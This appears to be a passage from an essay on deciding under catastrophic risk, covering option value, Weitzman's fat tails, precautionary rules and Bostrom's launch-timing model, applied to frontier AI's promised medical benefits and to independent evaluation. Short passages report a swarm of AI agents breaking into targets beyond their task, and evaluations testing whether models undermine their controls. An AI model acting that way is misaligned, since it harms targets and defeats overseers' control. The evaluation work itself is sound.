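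Now suppose the company can stop the harm. If the product is dangerous, it does $30 billion of harm in the first period, and the company then withdraws it. Releasing the product now is worth 10 − 0.1 × 30 + 0.9 × 10, or $16 billion.

| Decision | Value if the harm is irreversible ($ billion) | Value if the company can withdraw the product ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Release now | +5 | +16 |
| Wait for the study | +9 | +9 |
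| Never release | 0 | 0 |

The irreversible product passes the net-benefit test when compared with no product but fails it when compared with a later release. This result does not depend on risk aversion, because the calculation uses only expected values.

The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher made the general argument in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), and Claude Henry independently reached a similar result that year. Arrow and Fisher considered decisions such as whether to develop a wilderness and concluded that efficient policy would generally involve "some restriction of the activity." Economists call the extra value of keeping the choice open quasi-option value. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the effect holds more widely than economists had generally recognized, but can fail when people are very unwilling to trade benefits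 in one period for benefits in another.

Waiting is useful only if it brings better information. *Quasi-option value*, a chapter of the OECD's manual on cost-benefit analysis, notes that delay gains nothing if nobody can resolve the ignorance. In the example, waiting for a study that catches half of dangerous products is worth $2 billion, which is less than releasing the product now. The study has to catch about 71 percent of them before waiting is the better choice.

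The value of waiting for more information also depends on whether it can be gathered before the product is widely used. Merck could have run the trial that exposed Vioxx's risk to the heart before putting the drug on sale, but a small trial will not reveal a danger that appears only when a product is in use everywhere. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, a forum post, points out that delay itself often reduces the total benefit and sometimes means missing the chance to act.

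Precautions can be irreversible too. Pindyck (2010), in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, observes that carbon dioxide stays in the air for a very long time, which favors cutting emissions early, but that money spent on insulation or cleaner cars cannot be recovered, which favors waiting. A similar conflict arises over any restriction that would be hard to lift.

### Weitzman's argument about fat tails

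The tail of a probability distribution gives the chances of extreme outcomes. In a thin-tailed distribution, these chances shrink exponentially or faster as the outcomes get worse, while in a fat-tailed one they shrink more slowly. Pindyck compares a thin-tailed and a fat-tailed distribution for global warming by the end of the century, both chosen to give about a 10 percent chance of at least 4.5°C.

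| Warming of at least | Thin-tailed distribution | Fat-tailed distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5°C | 10.5% | 10.3% |
| 10°C | 0.67% | 4.1% |
| 20°C | 0.0045% | 1.7% |

The two curves would be hard to tell apart based on ordinary experience, but 20°C of warming is almost 400 times as likely under the fat-tailed one.

The Harvard economist Martin Weitzman (2008) argued in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* that anyone estimating an unprecedented danger should end up with a fat-tailed probability distribution. Suppose that warming follows a normal, thin-tailed bell curve of unknown width. Scientists have to estimate the width from limited data, so there is always some chance that it is much greater than they think. Averaging over all the possible widths gives a curve with fatter tails than the original. More data about ordinary outcomes does not remove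 the problem, because extreme events are too rare to supply much data.

He combined this with the standard assumption that an extra dollar matters more to poorer people. In the common version he used, a person whose consumption falls to a tenth of its former level values an extra dollar 100 times as much. As outcomes get worse, their probability falls but the value of preventing them rises, and with a fat enough tail the value rises faster than the probability falls. The expected value of an extra dollar in the future is then infinite. Weitzman called this the Dismal Theorem. Taken literally, it means that society should give up nearly everything to reduce the danger slightly.

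Weitzman did not take it literally. He limited the loss by putting a price on civilization, comparable to the price that economists infer from what people pay to avoid small risks of death. That price is about 100 times a person's yearly consumption, and he thought that the figure for civilization should be much higher. If V is this multiple and q is the probability of a life-ending catastrophe, his formulas give the share of consumption worth paying to remove the risk:

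Share = qV / (1 + qV)

With q at 0.5 percent and V at 1,000, qV is 5 and the share is 5/6, or 83 percent, as Weitzman reported. With V at 100, the share is 33 percent. The advice therefore depends heavily on V, which nobody knows how to measure.

### Replies to Weitzman

Pindyck argues that because zero consumption usually means death, an extra dollar should be worth a great deal to someone who consumes almost nothing, but not an infinite amount. If the dollar's value has an upper limit, a fat tail no longer justifies spending everything to avoid catastrophe, and a thin tail can justify spending more than a fat one. The next table applies his formulas, in which 10°C of warming destroys 91 percent of consumption. It gives the expected value of an extra future dollar relative to a dollar today, if the future dollar's value stops rising beyond a certain temperature.

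| Value stops rising at | Thin-tailed distribution | Fat-tailed distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 8°C | 12.2 | 11.0 |
| 10°C | 12.6 | 12.8 |
| 15°C | 13.0 | 17.0 |
| No limit | 13.0 | Infinite |

With a limit at 8°C, the thin tail gives slightly more reason to act than the fat tail, which supports Pindyck. But moving the limit from 8°C to 15°C barely changes the thin-tailed answer and raises the fat-tailed one by more than half. Weitzman had expected this reply, and wrote that it is easy to remove the infinity, but that the answer then depends on limits "that we really do not understand." Weitzman (2011) later described himself as "far more committed to the simple basic ideas" than to the particulars of his approach.

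Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, objects that the theorem contains no policies, so it cannot show which ones are worthwhile. If nobody can stop the largest asteroids, for example, the damage they would do is no reason to spend more on asteroid defense. He also examined past collapses in countries' consumption and found that their distribution probably did not have a fat enough tail for the theorem to apply. That evidence is reassuring about wars and depressions, but it cannot include disasters that nobody survived.

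Weitzman admitted that his argument might apply to other dangers, including pandemics, nuclear proliferation and "runaway computer systems." He asked whether acting on it everywhere would "freeze all progress" and said he did not know the full answer. He thought dangers differ in how much we know about them. Astronomers can put the chance of a huge impact very low because they have counted asteroids and past collisions, but no one had ever added so much carbon dioxide to the air so quickly.

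### Precautionary rules

Someone who distrusts the probabilities could use a rule that does not depend on them. The 1992 Rio Declaration says that when serious or irreversible damage threatens, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures to prevent it. The 1998 Wingspread Conference, a meeting of about 35 scientists, lawyers, officials and environmentalists, produced a stronger statement that puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. Howard's 1925 argument for selling leaded gasoline until somebody proved it harmful would fail under either rule, although the makers could have argued that no substitute was cost-effective.

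The most exact version is maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is best. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* shows why the rule is unsuitable for some decisions. Suppose one option yields either 7 or 6 and another yields either 15 or 5. Maximin requires choosing the first, because its worst outcome is 6 rather than 5, even if the second has a 99 percent chance of yielding 15.

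The philosopher Stephen Gardiner therefore restricted maximin in 2006 to decisions that meet four conditions, adapted from Rawls:

1. Nobody can know the probabilities, or estimates of them are extremely insecure.
2. The decision-makers care relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
3. The options that maximin rejects could have unacceptable outcomes.
4. The outcomes are realistic.

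Leaded gasoline in 1925 arguably met all four conditions. Nobody knew the odds of widespread poisoning, switching to something else would have cost drivers perhaps a few cents a gallon, poisoning the public was unacceptable, and Hamilton's knowledge of lead made the threat realistic. Vioxx failed the first condition once the APPROVe trial had measured its risk. Spraying houses with DDT where malaria is common fails the second, because the families would care a great deal about the lives it saves.

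For frontier AI, people will probably disagree most about the second condition. Someone content with slower progress may think it holds, while a patient waiting for a cure will not.

### Whether precaution forbids everything

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that strong precautionary rules contradict themselves. If a society must regulate every possible health risk, however speculative the evidence, it must restrict DDT because the pesticide might cause cancer. But restricting DDT might cause malaria deaths, so the same rule also forbids the restriction.

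An example from Hansson shows that even identifying the cautious choice can be hard. A lake seems to be dying. Adding an iron compound might save it, might be unnecessary because the lake would recover anyway, or might fail. The compound would also harm animals that drink the water. Hansson values the death of the lake at −12 and the harm to animals at −5. The worst outcome of adding iron is −17, because the lake could die anyway, and the worst outcome of doing nothing is −12, so maximin favors doing nothing. Minimax regret instead compares each choice with what would have been best in hindsight. Doing nothing could turn out at most 7 points worse than adding iron, while adding iron could turn out at most 5 points worse than doing nothing, so this rule favors adding iron.

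Gardiner's restrictions answer Sunstein's objection by limiting when the rule applies. If both regulating and not regulating could end in disaster, no option guarantees an acceptable minimum, so maximin does not apply and the decision-maker has to compare the dangers in some other way. The Internet Encyclopedia also reports the reply that the dangers of acting and not acting are seldom equal, so a rule triggered only by serious threats will usually favor either acting or not acting.

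The fourth condition requires the threat to be realistic. The philosopher Jeroen Hopster writes that nobody should take precautions against "any dreamed-up catastrophe, however fanciful," and notes that Henry Shue calls this the "anti-paranoia requirement." Realistic threats are hard to identify, though, because an unprecedented disaster has no track record, so a critic can call almost any such threat fanciful.

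Other philosophers doubt that one formula can work. *There is no core to precaution* argues that a few practices used in navigation match people's intuitions better than Gardiner's rule. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) defends giving extra weight to bad outcomes even when their probabilities are known, and shows how to do so without considering only the worst one. This approach seems more useful than strict maximin for judging a possible catastrophe, because it lets a decision-maker treat a 5 percent risk differently from a 0.005 percent one.

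### The case against treating catastrophe differently

A defender of a risky technology can reply that delaying it also causes deaths. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose the technology would prevent 1 percent of these deaths, and a year of extra safety work would cut the risk of extinction from 1 percent to 0.9 percent. The delay would lead to 600,000 deaths but save 8 million lives in expectation, so it would be worthwhile. If the technology would prevent half of all deaths, the same delay would lead to 30 million deaths and would no longer be worthwhile, unless we also count future generations. Nick Bostrom and the economist Charles Jones have modeled this kind of tradeoff for AI.

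Tiny probabilities cause a separate problem. In the thought experiment Pascal's mugging, an unarmed stranger asks for your wallet and promises to return tomorrow with a fortune. You hardly believe him, but he can keep raising the promise until the expected value favors handing over the wallet. Nordhaus makes the same point with an asteroid that the world could deflect for $10 trillion. If the loss has no limit, as under the utility function in the Dismal Theorem, the world should pay however small the chance of impact, even far below 1 in 10 billion. Nobody can tell 1 in 10 billion from 1 in 10 trillion for an unprecedented event, so the advice depends on guesses that may be wrong by a factor of a thousand.

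Ignoring every risk below some cutoff would stop this, but Weitzman calls such cutoffs arbitrary. Cutoffs also let small risks accumulate. If a thousand projects each carry a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone, each could fall below the cutoff, but together they carry about a 0.1 percent chance of killing everyone, which amounts to 8 million expected deaths.

Nordhaus illustrates a better test with building codes for earthquakes. Planners can write the code for earthquakes with at least a 1 percent chance each year, then repeat the analysis for 0.1 percent, 0.01 percent and so on. If the recommended distance from the fault soon stops changing, the code is sound. If it keeps growing, the result depends on the rarest earthquakes and the calculation cannot settle the matter. A 1 percent risk of extinction is not tiny in this sense. It is larger than an American's lifetime risk of dying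 in a fire at the 1913 rate, which the country rewrote its building codes to reduce.

Vast benefits can distort an expected-value calculation as easily as vast losses can. A company that claims a one-in-a-million chance of making a trillion extra lives possible can credit itself with a million expected lives. Diminishing returns limit this distortion when the benefit is wealth. Under the preferences in Weitzman's example, doubling everyone's income adds half as much welfare as halving it removes, the next doubling adds a quarter as much, and all possible doublings together add only as much as one halving removes. Someone with those preferences and V at 1,000 would refuse a 0.1 percent risk of extinction in exchange for unlimited wealth. With V at 100, the limit is about 1 percent.

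A second healthy decade may be worth as much as the first, whereas extra wealth tends to matter less the more people already have. A developer promising cures therefore has a stronger argument than one promising abundance, but only if the cures are likely. If critics have to show that a catastrophe is realistic before it counts, the developer should have to show that the benefit is realistic too.

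## What AI developers promise and what has been delivered

The benefit frontier AI developers promise most often is curing disease. Cancer alone kills about 10 million people a year, so even partial success would do far more good than leaded gasoline or Vioxx could have.

### Amodei's forecast

The most detailed version of this promise is in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) by Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. He predicted that AI could compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years. He thought this might prevent or treat nearly all natural infectious disease, cut cancer deaths by 95 percent or more, cure most mental illness and double the human lifespan to about 150 years.

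He reasoned that about one major discovery a year, such as the gene-editing tool CRISPR, arguably drives more than half of the progress in biology. The same few people often make several of these discoveries, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Many discoveries could also have come sooner. Biologists had known about the bacterial system behind CRISPR since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realize that it could edit genes. If a shortage of talent limits discovery, millions of copies of an AI system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner could speed it up at least tenfold. He did not predict a hundredfold gain, because experiments on cells and animals take time and some depend on the results of earlier ones.

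Amodei notes that cancer death rates have been falling by about 2 percent a year. At that pace, 50 years of progress would cut them by 64 percent and 100 years by 87 percent. The 95 percent cut he forecasts would take about 148 years, longer than the 50 to 100 years of progress he expects AI to compress. Even a 64 percent cut would save more than 6 million lives a year at today's death toll.

Amodei's forecast has become less conditional since 2024. His original 5 to 10 years began only when "powerful AI" arrived, which he thought could happen as early as 2026 or take much longer. Amodei (2026) wrote in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that AI could cure most major diseases in "the next 5–10 years". In an investor video released on 10 November, he said cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness "will be relics of the past in, I think, less than a decade", according to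 Financial Express' *‘Cancer, Alzheimer’s will be relics of the past’*. The target dates have hardly moved, because his fastest 2024 timeline already pointed to 2031 to 2036. But that timeline assumed powerful AI would exist by about 2026, and his 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* still put it a year or two away if current trends held.

In 2024 Amodei had explained why Anthropic said little about benefits. He wrote that AI companies that dwell on them "can come off like propagandists", and that he thought it was bad for the soul to spend too much time "talking your book", or promoting what you stand to profit from. The November video was part of a share sale in which Anthropic planned to issue about 801 million new shares at $70 to $78 each, raising $56 billion to $63 billion. Amodei had published most of the forecast two years earlier, so he did not invent it for investors. But a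 forecast that helps to sell shares should be checked at least as carefully as Howard's claims about fuel savings.

### Three uses of the promise

Developers and investors use the promise of cures to explain why the work is worth doing, to justify continuing despite the danger, and to oppose delay. The first use requires the least evidence. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has suggested that AI could shorten a decade of drug discovery to weeks and bring the "end of disease". A scientist can reasonably devote a career to that hope even if the odds are poor, but the hope does not give people exposed to the danger a reason to accept it.

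Amodei cited AI's promised benefits to justify continuing development when he wrote that not building it "deprives humanity of benefits or simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". These two outcomes depend on different assumptions about whether others would build it. If nobody else would, stopping would lose the cures but also remove the danger. If rivals would build it anyway, most of the cures would probably still come, and Anthropic's contribution would be whatever it adds by making AI safer or keeping it in better hands. The company cannot claim credit for all the cures while also arguing that its rivals would build the same systems without it.

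Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, has used AI's promised benefits to argue for building more computing capacity. In *Abundant Intelligence* (September 2025), he wrote that 10 gigawatts of computing power might allow AI to find a cure for cancer or give every student a tutor, and that since nobody wants to choose between them, "let's go build". The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, whose firm invests in AI companies, has used the same promise to oppose delay. His *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) says that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and calls deaths that AI would have prevented if it had not been delayed "a form of murder".

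Developers who promise cures do not always demand speed. Amodei opened his September essay with the cures, then called on the industry to slow down, saying that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* reports that Altman and Elon Musk, who owns the AI company xAI, said they agreed. Amodei directs his argument against delay mainly at drug regulators, who he fears will slow the benefits.

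In 2023 Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The table shows how each speaker has used the promise, alongside what he has said about catastrophe.

| Speaker | Main use of the promise | What he has said about catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei | Explain the work and justify continuing with care | A 25 percent chance that things go "really, really badly" (2025) |
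| Altman | Justify building more | The worst case is "lights out for all of us" (2023) |
| Hassabis | Explain the work | The risk is not zero and probably not negligible (2025) |
| Musk | Explain the work | A 10 to 20 percent chance that AI ends humanity (2024) |
| Andreessen | Oppose delay | The idea that AI will decide to kill people is a "category error" (2023) |

Andreessen's position is consistent, because if the chance of catastrophe is close to zero, a delay only means more deaths. His conclusion doesn't follow for anyone who accepts the other estimates in the table. Amodei's 25 percent covers more than extinction, but if only a tenth of it meant extinction, the expected toll would be 2.5 percent of 8 billion people, or 200 million deaths. That is more than three years of deaths from all causes worldwide. These percentages are personal judgments that nobody can test, and Amodei (2026)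 said that nothing in *The Adolescence of Technology*, his essay on the dangers, was meant to convey "certainty or even likelihood".

### Makers who announce the danger

Howard played down the hazard of TEL in 1925, and asbestos manufacturers kept much of what they knew private. Amodei, by contrast, says openly that AI might help people make biological weapons and that companies might lose control of it. In his September essay he described an attack in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into targets unrelated to their task, including Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He worried that in 6 to 12 months a similar swarm might be able to take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

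This openness gives the public a warning before a disaster, which the men at Bayway never had. It also gives governments a reason to act. Amodei wants independent testers to examine the most powerful models for four kinds of danger, and he wants the government to be able to block a model's release if the risk is unacceptable. That is much closer to how the FDA treats drugs than to the burden of proof Howard wanted.

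But a warning does not make a product safer, and it removes the excuse of ignorance, since a company that estimates a danger and continues has chosen to take the risk. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, left the industry in September 2026 and accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives". Other critics suspect that companies talk about danger to advertise how powerful their products are. Amodei acknowledges that people have accused Anthropic of hype, but the company's support for binding rules, which would cost it money, is some evidence against that suspicion.

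### What had arrived by late 2026

NDTV's *Cancer Will Be History In 10 Years* reports that no AI-designed drug had reached full clinical adoption. One of the most encouraging results so far is for rentosertib, a drug for a fatal scarring of the lungs. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the drug's biological target and to design the molecule. In a trial of 71 patients published in 2025, the 18 patients on the highest dose could breathe out an average of 98 milliliters more air after 12 weeks, while the 17 on placebo could breathe out an average of 20 milliliters less. The trial mainly tested safety, and these groups are too small to show whether the drug works.

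A 2024 review by Jayatunga and colleagues, *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?*, found that 80 to 90 percent of AI-discovered molecules passed the first stage of trials, which mainly tests safety. That is well above the usual rate. In the second stage, which begins to test whether a drug works, about 40 percent passed, roughly the same as other drugs. The samples were small, but the results suggest that AI was better at designing safe molecules than at identifying what causes a disease.

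Jeff Leiden, executive chairman of Vertex Pharmaceuticals, called the forecasts "complete BS", according to NDTV Profit's *Cancer, Alzheimer’s To Be Cured In 10 Years?*. He said that about 50 AI companies had worked on 10,000 compounds and none had produced a working drug on its own. His standard is strict, because a tool that saved his chemists two years of work would fail it. His evidence is a good reason to doubt that the cures are already on their way, but it comes from existing tools and cannot show what the much more capable system in Amodei's forecast would do.

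Google DeepMind's AI system AlphaFold has already predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins, which can save laboratories a lot of work. Amodei cites it as proof of principle but also calls it a narrow tool, and a narrow tool's success is weaker evidence that society needs the riskier general-purpose systems.

Reuters reported that Anthropic announced in September 2026 that Claude, a general-purpose AI system, had helped to discover a novel enzyme system. The New York Times then reported that a group in Copenhagen had already studied the enzyme system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. The value of Claude's help depends on how much time it saved the group. Saving six months, for example, would be useful but much less than a whole discovery.

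AI has advanced faster in mathematics. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by a model it had not released, many with proofs that a computer can check line by line. The company warned that the rest could contain errors. The manuscripts are good evidence that AI can reason about hard problems, but weaker evidence that it can produce cures, which also require laboratory experiments and clinical trials.

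A large gain at one stage of software development can shrink before it reaches users. In a study MIT Sloan described in September 2026, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but releases of finished software by only 30 percent, with no matching rise in downloads. Writing code had become much faster, but the steps between writing it and finding users had not kept up.

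### Why cures could take longer

Drug development has similar slow steps. According to NDTV Profit, it takes 10 to 12 years, and Amodei estimates that the regulatory part, including trials, takes 7 to 8. If AI made the earlier work instantaneous but didn't shorten the regulatory part, a drug begun in late 2026 would reach patients in late 2033 or 2034. Companies could test many drugs at once, but they would have little time to learn from failures and try again before 2036.

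In *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*, Teslo argues that Amodei confuses a trial's chance of success with its speed. Only about 10 percent of drugs that enter trials succeed, and AI may raise that figure. But companies would still have to recruit patients, satisfy regulators and wait for the disease to run its course.

Teslo's best example is osteoporosis, which weakens bones. Rats without ovaries lose bone much as women do after menopause, so researchers can predict unusually well which drugs will work. Final-stage trials of osteoporosis drugs succeed 83.7 percent of the time, compared with about 57.8 percent across all diseases. Yet only two drugs remain in late-stage development. Fractures are rare, so a trial typically follows 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years and costs $500 million to $1 billion. Proving a benefit was still so expensive that better predictions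 did not attract investment.

Amodei answers that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work. The average cancer drug extends life by a few months, and only a huge study can detect an effect that small. When something works very well, approval is much faster, as with the mRNA COVID vaccines, which took nine months. He expects each drug to take about a year, with many drugs in development at once and a few attempts at each disease.

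The statistics support him on the size of trials. If a fraction p₁ of untreated patients and p₂ of treated patients break a bone, each group needs roughly this many people:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

This gives the trial an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual threshold for significance. Suppose 1 percent of untreated patients break a bone each year, or 3 percent over three years.

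| Effect of the drug | People needed for a three-year trial | People needed for a one-year trial |
|---|---|---|
| Prevents 30 percent of fractures | 9,600 | 29,400 |
| Prevents 90 percent of fractures | 700 | 2,100 |

A trial could show in one year that a drug preventing nearly all fractures works, with fewer patients than a trial of an ordinary drug needs over three years. The dispute is therefore about whether AI will find drugs with very large effects, and not just drugs that are more likely to have a small effect.

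However, small, quick trials can miss harms. In the APPROVe trial, Vioxx added about 7 clotting events per 1,000 patients a year. A one-year trial of 2,100 people, half of them on the drug, would produce on average roughly 8 such events on placebo and 16 on the drug, a difference that chance could easily explain. Regulators might still accept that uncertainty for a drug that cured a fatal disease.

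A large effect also cannot shorten the wait for results when the disease takes decades to develop. A drug that prevents Alzheimer's might have to be started long before any symptoms appear. Researchers can use a surrogate endpoint, a measurement such as bone density that predicts the outcome patients care about, but regulators have to trust it first. Teslo reports that qualifying bone density for osteoporosis trials took 12 years. The delay came from scattered data, weak funding and a slow regulatory process, which a cleverer scientist could not fix alone. Slow trials also hold back AI, which needs data from human trials to learn which molecules will work in people.

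Teslo and Amodei largely agree on reform. Teslo wants American regulators to copy Australia, where ethics committees approve most early trials and companies only notify the regulator. Interviews with industry leaders suggest that this roughly halves the time needed to start giving patients the drug. Amodei wants regulators to prepare standards for accepting AI simulations and new surrogate endpoints, and warns that "without reforms, AI will simply jam or overload this system." The promised speed therefore depends partly on governments, which could achieve some of it even without more powerful AI.

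Manufacturing also adds delay. Amodei names CAR-T therapy among the major advances. For this treatment, technicians remove a patient's immune cells, reprogram them and put them back, so each batch usually treats one person. Amodei expects AI to make such tailored treatments much easier to produce. Ordinary vaccines are easier to make in bulk, but a year after regulators first authorized COVID vaccines, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose.

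### Who would receive the gains

That delay is a reason for caution about Musk's prediction that AI will eventually give everyone the medical care that the American president receives. Whether a cure reaches a patient depends on its price, who holds the patent and whether her country has working clinics. Nordhaus's estimate that innovators keep only a small share of the value they create gives some reason for optimism. Competition could pass the gains from AI on to buyers if several companies keep selling similar systems, but it could pass on much less if one company pulls far ahead.

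Amodei himself warns that the economy could become stuck on a "hypergrowth, hyper-inequality setting", in which AI replaces much human work while its owners collect the income. He suggests wage insurance for people who have to take lower-paid jobs, tax incentives for employers who avoid layoffs and, if job losses prove permanent, long-term income support. Taxes on AI companies or on capital gains could pay for it.

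Such a program would bring a Kaldor-Hicks gain closer to a Pareto improvement, because the winners would actually pay the losers. For now, it is mostly a proposal. The nearest thing to actual compensation is Anthropic's much smaller pledge to cover increases in electricity prices that its data centers cause.

Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth. When OpenAI reorganized in October 2025, its nonprofit foundation received about 26 percent of the company and committed $25 billion to health research and to making society more resilient to AI. These sums are large, but the people who pledged them chose the amounts and the causes. A public tax would give the people who bear the risk a say in those decisions. Neither the pledges nor a tax could compensate anyone after a catastrophe that killed everyone, and the Manville trust shows how little money may be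 left for victims even after a smaller disaster.

### Who checks the claims

An outsider needs access to a developer's unreleased models and internal data to check its claims about danger. In September 2026 Amodei proposed embedded evaluators, independent researchers who work inside a company with roughly the access its own staff have. He compared them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks.

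Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, had begun to receive employee-level access. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, six METR researchers got company laptops, office space and internal tools. Anthropic gave up the right to block what they publish, though it can ask them to remove narrow categories of information, such as customer data and model architecture details. METR can then say publicly whether it thinks the removals were justified. These terms leave METR far freer than the Bureau of Mines was when General Motors paid for the Bureau's study of leaded gasoline.

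An earlier METR project shows how much a company can still withhold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), done under an agreement separate from the embedded program, studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could state its main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said the removals were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers."

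METR found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that removing details made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing them would help others develop AI faster and so increase the danger. He may be right, but readers still have to trust METR's judgment on evidence they cannot see, and Anthropic's judgment on which evidence was too dangerous to publish.

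OpenAI has allowed less access than Altman promised. In September he said that evaluators would have "employee-like access". In November OpenAI named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as evaluators. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine the controls on them. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that evaluators can speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved in advance and cannot read its internal messages. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees OpenAI had fired, called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise". OpenAI replied that no standards for such evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

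Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, credits the program with choosing credible groups but says it falls short of the pledge. He quotes Apollo's terms, under which OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can say so. Goodfire's work is less independent because its main audience is OpenAI's researchers.

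All these evaluators examine danger, and none has the job of checking the promised benefits. The FDA will review any particular drug that AI helps to design, but no regulator judges whether the technology as a whole is on course to cure most diseases. Developers could make that easier to check by publishing forecasts with dates and measurements. If cancer death rates keep falling by 2 percent a year, for example, they will be about 18 percent lower in 2036, so only a larger fall could count as evidence that AI had sped up the cure.

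## Whether slower or narrower AI development would lose the benefits

Any proposal to slow AI development has to account for the people who would die waiting for its cures. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who has long warned about human extinction, makes the most detailed attempt to do this in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He concludes that people alive today could gain from an early launch of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, even if it carried a high risk of killing everyone.

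### Forty years of life against 1,400

Bostrom starts with a choice between launching now and never launching. He puts the average person's remaining life at 40 years, because global life expectancy is about 73 and the median age is a little over 30. He then assumes that a successful superintelligence would hold everyone's yearly chance of dying at about 0.07 percent, the rate for healthy 20-year-olds in rich countries. At that rate people would live another 1,400 years on average. If a launch has a probability x of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy when:

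(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below about 97 percent, but the limit depends heavily on how many years AI would add.

| Average years left after a successful launch | Highest risk at which launching raises life expectancy |
|---|---|
| 44 | 9% |
| 60 | 33% |
| 120 | 67% |
| 1,400 | 97% |

The 60-year row is Bostrom's cautious case, in which AI adds only 20 years of life. The 120-year row roughly matches Amodei's forecast of a 150-year lifespan.

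A higher average does not make a gamble acceptable. Suppose a superintelligence were certain to kill 97 percent of people and give the other 3 percent 1,400 years each. The average would be 42 years, so this plan passes the same test, but hardly anyone would approve of it. Bostrom told online critics that the simple model shows only when life expectancy rises, not which risks are acceptable. He also said that deliberately killing people may be morally different from letting a technology go ahead, and that the plan would leave people with very unequal lives. These are fair distinctions. But the plan would leave 240 million survivors, while a 97 percent risk of extinction would probably leave nobody, which is worse for anyone who cares whether humanity continues.

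### How long to wait for safer AI

Bostrom's next model allows for waiting while researchers make the system safer. Each year of waiting, a person has a 2.5 percent chance of dying (1 in 40), and safety work removes a fixed proportion of the remaining extinction risk. The best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to:

Risk at launch = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

Here m₀ is the death rate before launch (0.025), m₁ is the death rate afterwards (about 0.0007), and r is the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. If the risk falls by 10 percent a year, r is 0.105 and it is best to launch when the risk has fallen to 18.6 percent. The table applies his formulas to nine cases.

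| Risk if launched today | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Launch now | Launch now | Wait 7 months |
| 20% | Launch now | Wait 8 months | Wait 2.6 years |
| 50% | Launch now | Wait 9.4 years | Wait 3.9 years |

The longest waits make sense when safety work moves at an intermediate speed. If it is slow, waiting achieves too little to justify the deaths in the meantime, and if it is very fast, the wait can be short because the work is soon done.

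Changing the assumptions can change the advice from waiting to launching now. In the middle case, with a 20 percent risk that falls by 10 percent a year, the best wait is eight months. If people value each future year 3 percent less than the one before, the centuries after a successful launch count for less and the best wait rises to 2.6 years. If life after the launch would also be twice as good, it is best to launch now.

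The 2.5 percent death rate also makes the model favor too short a wait. It gives everyone the same yearly chance of dying, whatever their age, which would mean 200 million deaths next year in a world of 8 billion. Bostrom says that 170,000 people die each day, which is about 62 million a year, or 0.78 percent of the population. Most people have many years before their risk of dying becomes high, so fewer would die during a short wait than his model implies. With 0.78 percent in the formula, the best wait in the middle case is about 11 years instead of eight months. The actual best wait is somewhat shorter than 11 years, because today's population would age and its death rate would rise.

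Bostrom also lets the pace of safety work vary. Before an advanced system exists, researchers can study only its weaker predecessors. Once it exists, they can test it under controlled conditions and use it to help with the work. He expects very rapid progress for the first weeks or months, fast progress for about another year, and then diminishing returns. Under these assumptions, the best plan is often to reach the capability quickly and then pause for months or a few years before deploying it, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth." If researchers can test the system during the pause, the launch date should depend on the results.

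He lists important things the models leave out. They count only the length and quality of existing people's lives, so future generations have no weight, and they treat the launch date as something one decision-maker can set. For these reasons he writes that the analysis "does not on its own imply support for any particular policy prescriptions."

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström regards that disclaimer as a way to avoid responsibility for a reckless conclusion. In *Full speed ahead!*, he objects that most people care about more than their own years of well-being, and that he cares about future generations. Bostrom told online critics that he doesn't claim the narrow view is correct, and that it can be useful to study one part of a complicated ethical question at a time. He also pointed out that governments usually give little weight to people who might be born centuries from now.

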